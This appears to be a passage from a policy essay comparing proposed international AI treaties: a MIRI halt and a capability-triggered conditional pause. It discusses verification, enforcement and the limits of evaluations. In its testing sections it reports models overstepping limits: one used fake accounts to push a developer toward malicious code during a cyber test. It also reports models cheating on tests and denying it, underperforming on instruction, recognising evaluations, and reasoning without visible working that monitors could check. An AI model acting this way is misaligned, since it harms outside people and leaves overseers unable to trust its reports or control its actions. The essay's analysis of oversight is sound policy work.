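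AI itself makes the research ban harder to enforce. The draft said in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance research towards superintelligence, so the treaty could concentrate on preventing new ones. It warned that once models could advance that research, inspectors would also have to control how people used them, which would be more intrusive. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A halt that began then would let members keep models that could help them break the research ban. Inspectors could monitor requests to models on large clusters, much as AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but they could not see how someone used a downloaded model on 16 unregistered chips.

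### Judging and punishing violations

If the Executive Council finds that a member has broken the treaty, the Council can demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

The consensus rule makes this procedure weak against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Under the draft, either could block an inspection of a site on its territory or a finding against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The commission that oversaw the 2015 Iran deal could also act without Iran's consent. American and Chinese negotiators might never accept a rule that lets the council act without their countries'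 consent, but without one the council can judge only smaller members.

Between the two founders, enforcement would depend on each side's own intelligence-gathering and its willingness to act alone. Any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at ASI could take Protective Actions without the council's permission. It could use them only as a last resort, and would have to explain them publicly and stop once the danger was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but Beijing seems very unlikely to honour that promise after an American missile hit a Chinese data centre. Scher and his co-authors reply that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence. Written rules could also set limits, such as a ban on using an attack to seize territory or change a government.

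The treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build ASI. This would include a company secretly using 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a translation model, though any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

The treaty would also be enforced against states that never joined. The draft justifies this as self-defence under the UN Charter, which it reads as allowing action before an attack. Many governments reject that reading, and a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not signed it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team responds that pressure would increase in steps, starting with sanctions, then cyber operations, and only then the seizure or destruction of hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with such states.

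Neither example is encouraging. North Korea built its bomb despite the sanctions, as the draft's commentary acknowledges, and the attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to account for its most highly enriched uranium. Someone might also copy a model's weights elsewhere before an air strike hit the data centre. Threatening to strike a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty, such as Russia, would be dangerous and hard to do credibly. Denying Russia chips is a better option, since it cannot make advanced AI chips itself and the coalition would control almost every supplier.

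### Why would the leader join?

Critics doubt that the United States would give up a race it is winning. Scher and his co-authors count the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. They reply that a lead has no value if the winner cannot control what it builds, and that even a 10% chance of extinction far exceeds the risks governments accept elsewhere. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the United States needs China to stop too.

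The treaty might preserve more of the United States' lead over China than its proponents concede. Both countries would keep their existing models and face the same cap on further training, so the United States would start the halt with better models and perhaps ten times as much computing power to run them. The halt would freeze part of this advantage, and China might object to that more than the United States would object to the halt.

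The reply also depends on leaders taking the danger seriously. In 2025, Scher and his co-authors wrote that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they described a gradual route that starts with joint declarations, research on verification and communication channels. The American position has moved no closer to a halt since then. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel resembles one of the early steps, but it is still far from the third stage, in which the two countries would negotiate a ban on large training runs.

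### Permanent surveillance

The power to track chips, read training code and question scientists under the treaty could help an authoritarian government. Scher and his co-authors accept this but argue that the present course is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers and international oversight would reduce abuse.

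The comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a distant danger. The surveillance would also have to grow if some research continued despite the ban. If training became three times as efficient each year, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, and less than one after three. The treaty would then cover ordinary people's computers. Scher and his co-authors say such monitoring might not be feasible and would not be morally desirable, and they argue for stopping the research early for this reason.

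### Ending the halt

The treaty has no expiry date, and its text sets no conditions for lifting the limits. The accompanying paper suggests some, including safety research with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The last condition addresses a weakness in Gan's model of a pause, in which a two-year halt left a 79% risk if the second country still had to complete its own development.

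The first condition may be difficult to meet during a halt. Researchers could test their methods on existing models and on small new ones, but not on the much more capable systems that the methods are meant for. Allowing larger test models would bring back some of the risk that the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and his co-authors leave the exact conditions open. They say that a treaty designed for a long halt still lets leaders choose a shorter one, and they provide for a review conference every three years.

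The conference could not lift the limits on its own, because amendments need the consensus of the Executive Council. If American experts judged a method safe but Chinese officials disagreed or preferred the halt to continue, the limits would stay. The United States could leave after 12 months' notice, but if it followed the withdrawal rules, it would first have to give up the chips it needed to resume AI development.

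## A proposed treaty triggered by dangerous capabilities

MIRI's halt would apply as soon as the treaty took effect, whether or not any model had proved dangerous. A conditional treaty would let states keep training larger models and require them to stop only when tests showed that one was too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit group, proposed this in a *Time* article in late 2024, reposted as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. The proposal built on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect only if an AI system shows a specified dangerous capability, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and turned the idea into a list of provisions.

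### What the treaty would require

The treaty would be binding and would start from a compute threshold. Any model above the threshold would come under oversight, even one that turned out to be harmless. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold.

The institutes would test each of these models periodically during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's information security, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. They could also audit its governance, including how it manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear plants, where its experts read procedures and interview employees. Cloud providers would identify their customers and report how much compute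 they used, and states would track chips and inspect data centres.

If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make sure that development paused. Scholefield and her co-authors want the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models, and say it would have to include the United States and China.

The proposal's wording leaves a gap when the institutes are unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They "should be convinced" that it does not, but governments must pause its development only if the institutes "determine" that it does. METR reached this kind of uncertain result in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, which is different from finding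 that the risk was high.

The treaty also needs a definition of "unacceptable". The *Time* article suggests letting developers continue if they can show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% a year, which it says is the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate such small risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for AI models. Even if one test could stand in for a year of use, an institute would need about 150,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. The institutes would therefore have to use their judgement. A reader of the repost objected that the proposal left its crucial details to the institutes, and the reply conceded that others still had to settle when to pause.

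### What earlier proposals agree on

Most of the proposals in the review start from a compute threshold and would revise it as algorithms improve. The international proposals set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a few add a third, above which nobody could. The conditional treaty has no second or third threshold, and it would not exempt an international laboratory from its rules.

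The proposals also differ on who should bear the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to show that their models are safe, as firms in other high-risk industries do, though they admit that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

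Researchers agree even less about the legal form. Some favour a treaty with detailed duties. Others prefer a framework convention, which sets broad aims first and adds specific rules later, as the UN climate convention did. A third group expects great-power rivalry to prevent any treaty in the near term and would build on voluntary standards and existing forums instead.

The review finds three main inducements to join: a share in joint research, a share of AI's benefits, and trade. Scholefield and colleagues consider the last two the most promising. They cite a study which found that treaties on trade or finance, and treaties with means of enforcement, have worked better than others. In one proposal, states that met the standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that did not. But the list of treaty provisions includes none of these inducements.

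A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post suggests that a deal could benefit China in a different way, by replacing American export controls with rules under which the two countries govern computing power on equal terms. China would probably value that, but the United States would be giving up its main economic leverage over Chinese AI in return for a duty that might never apply.

### One model, from declaration to pause

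Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a Chinese company declares a training run of 10^26 on 50,000 H200s. Under the assumptions used earlier, the run takes 58 days and crosses the threshold on the sixth day, so the auditors have to be ready before it begins. On day 30 the Chinese institute tests a checkpoint and finds that it can answer difficult questions about making a pathogen. The company replies that good answers do not show that the model could help a real novice. Righetti likewise argues that a model that fails today's tests is probably safe in this respect, but that passing them does not show it is dangerous.

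If the American institute asked to run its own test, Beijing could refuse on security grounds. Scholefield and her co-authors expect this difficulty, noting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so each would have to accept the others' results. Any finding against a country's model would therefore come from that country's own institute. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it made cooperation agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026, but cooperation is easier between countries that already trust each other.

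| Step | What should happen | How a state could delay or contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The company reports the compute it plans to use | Leave out later stages of training, or split one run into several |
| Audit | An institute tests the model at agreed intervals | Grant access late, or allow questions only |
| Result | The institute reports what the model can do | Call the test unrealistic and ask for another |
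| Judgement | The institutes decide whether the risk is acceptable | Support its own institute against the foreign ones |
| Pause | The government stops the work | Stop one project and continue the research in another |

If a second test takes a month, the training run ends before the result arrives, and the company has the finished weights. The treaty therefore needs a rule for whether training can continue during a dispute. Letting it continue would reward the company for prolonging the dispute, but requiring it to stop could allow a rival's institute to delay a competitor on weak evidence. A short automatic pause with a fixed end date would limit both kinds of abuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests escalating responses to ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification through closer inspection to temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties.

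Scholefield and her co-authors do not name a body to settle such a dispute. An international institution might carry out inspections, but each state would be responsible for pausing its own developers. The Chinese government could therefore support its institute, declare the risk acceptable and say it had complied with the treaty.

### What a test can miss

In 2024 AISI said that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A test shows what a model did with particular instructions, tools and time, and someone else may get it to do more. Suppose a model finds a working cyberattack in 2% of independent attempts. Testers who let it try ten times have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who runs it 200 times has a 98% chance of getting a working attack. A model that passed its tests can therefore become dangerous when someone uses more computation, even if the model itself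 hasn't changed.

More realistic tests are also riskier to run. In 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access, which a real attacker would have, and disabled the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. At one point it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

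AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. About two months after disclosing the incident, it said it could resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). The limits make the tests safer but less like the attacks they are meant to predict. A treaty would also have to specify whether developers could keep training while an institute was unable to test.

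Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tried, but they disagreed about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). If two cooperative organisations with access to the same models cannot agree on this, American and Chinese institutes are unlikely to.

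AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform when told to. In January 2026, the law firm CMS reported that there was not yet evidence of models doing so unprompted (*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*). Underperformance on instruction is already a problem for a treaty, because a government that wanted its model to pass an evaluation could have the developer train it to underperform on certain subjects. An institute with full access could check for this by briefly retraining the model to see whether the ability returned, but an institute that could only ask the model questions could not.

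Examiners can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but models now need to write out less of their reasoning. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let overseers follow what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

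Test scores can also overstate a model's abilities. AISI gave cyber tasks to five leading models, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A government told to pause could fairly ask whether its model had the dangerous skill or had found a shortcut in the test.

### Judgements that rest on weak models

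In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards. This kind of argument works only while tests can show that a model is too weak to do great harm.

Dangerous capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become too easy to tell strong models apart. The company had also discovered that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibilities that its models have stronger hidden abilities or recognise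 tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities change suddenly as models grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with measurement across public models.

Outside auditors have begun to check such claims, though on terms the developers accept. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A treaty could improve on this by giving public institutes authority that a developer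 could not withdraw, but the institutes would still be using the same tests.

Governments might also distrust the results of weapons tests, because the tests would have to be secret. A good test of whether a model could help make a pathogen covers the steps where most people who try fail, so publishing it would tell terrorists what to work on. The institutes could run it in secret on, for example, the trusted cluster described earlier. But a government told that its model had failed a rival's secret test could not examine the evidence, so it might suspect a trick and be unable to rule one out. Experts from a country both sides trusted could review the questions, if both sides accepted the risk of a leak.

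### A trigger already in dispute

There has been a preview of such an argument in Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research.

In August 2026 Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Days later METR, which had studied the company's internal data, said it was plausible that models from July had already crossed it, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). After reading METR's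 findings, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the evidence that Anthropic had withheld from publication.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put the acceleration at about 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The threshold of 2 is near the middle of that range, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose the range always runs from 35% below the estimate to 50% above it. An institute that had to show acceleration above 2 would need an estimate of about 3.1 or higher, while a developer that had to show acceleration below 2 would need one of about 1.3 or lower. For any estimate in between, the side without the burden of proof would win.

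Mowshowitz also notes that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Auditors who saw only released models would have got the lower figure. Anthropic invited this study, but a government facing an order to pause its most advanced programme would have much more reason to dispute the findings.

### A rule kept and a danger avoided

If all the problems of access were solved, inspectors could confirm that the right model took the right test and that nobody had tampered with the result. This would show that the developer had followed the rule, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a separate analysis must show whether the rule serves its purpose. A limit on FLOP or a maximum test score can be perfectly verifiable and still permit a dangerous model.

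Suppose institutes test 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The test flags 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 7 | 3 |
| Other models | 9 | 81 |

Three dangerous models would pass the test, and even perfect inspectors could only confirm that they had passed. Nine of the 16 flagged models would be harmless, so a government ordered to pause could truthfully say that most such orders were mistakes. Stricter marking would catch more dangerous models but also stop more harmless ones, so reducing both kinds of error would require a better test.

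The difference matters when states decide what to fund. Better ways of checking data centres would help prove which model took a test, but they would not show how much a model with that score would help a novice with a laboratory or a hacker with a month to work. Trials like the one Righetti proposes would come closer to measuring that, though a trial that takes months is hard to fit inside a 58-day training run.

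### Cheap to sign, harder to keep

The conditional duty appeals to people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away can support the treaty because the duty to pause should not apply until then, and someone who expects it in two years can support the treaty because the duty should apply soon. Ordinary models and specialised tools, such as those for climate modelling or finding medicines, would be unaffected. A government might accept these terms long before it would accept MIRI's halt, and the institutes would gain experience in the meantime.

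Audits, inspections and reports on cloud customers would begin before the trigger, as soon as the treaty took effect, and would bring risks of espionage. The larger burden would be the pause required after the trigger. A state that denies the trigger has been reached does so openly, so detection is certain. By the formula in the first section, the state will pause only if the benefit and penalty at stake together exceed what it would gain by continuing. With a benefit of 20 and a penalty of 5, it would pause if the gain were 5, as it might be for an ordinary model at the time of signing, but not if the gain were 300, as it might be for a model powerful enough to set off the trigger. Evidence that frightened the state's own leaders could lower that gain.

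Even a state that means to comply may stop too late. Suppose the institutes set the trigger 12 months of progress short of the danger point. If their tests miss abilities worth 4 months of progress, and the dispute lasts 3 months, developers stop with 5 months to spare. If AI doubles the pace, the remaining 8 months of progress take only 4, and developers stop with 1 month to spare. At that pace, a 5-month dispute would take them past the danger point. The institutes could set the trigger earlier, but then they would stop more models that are harmless, and states would have less reason to sign.
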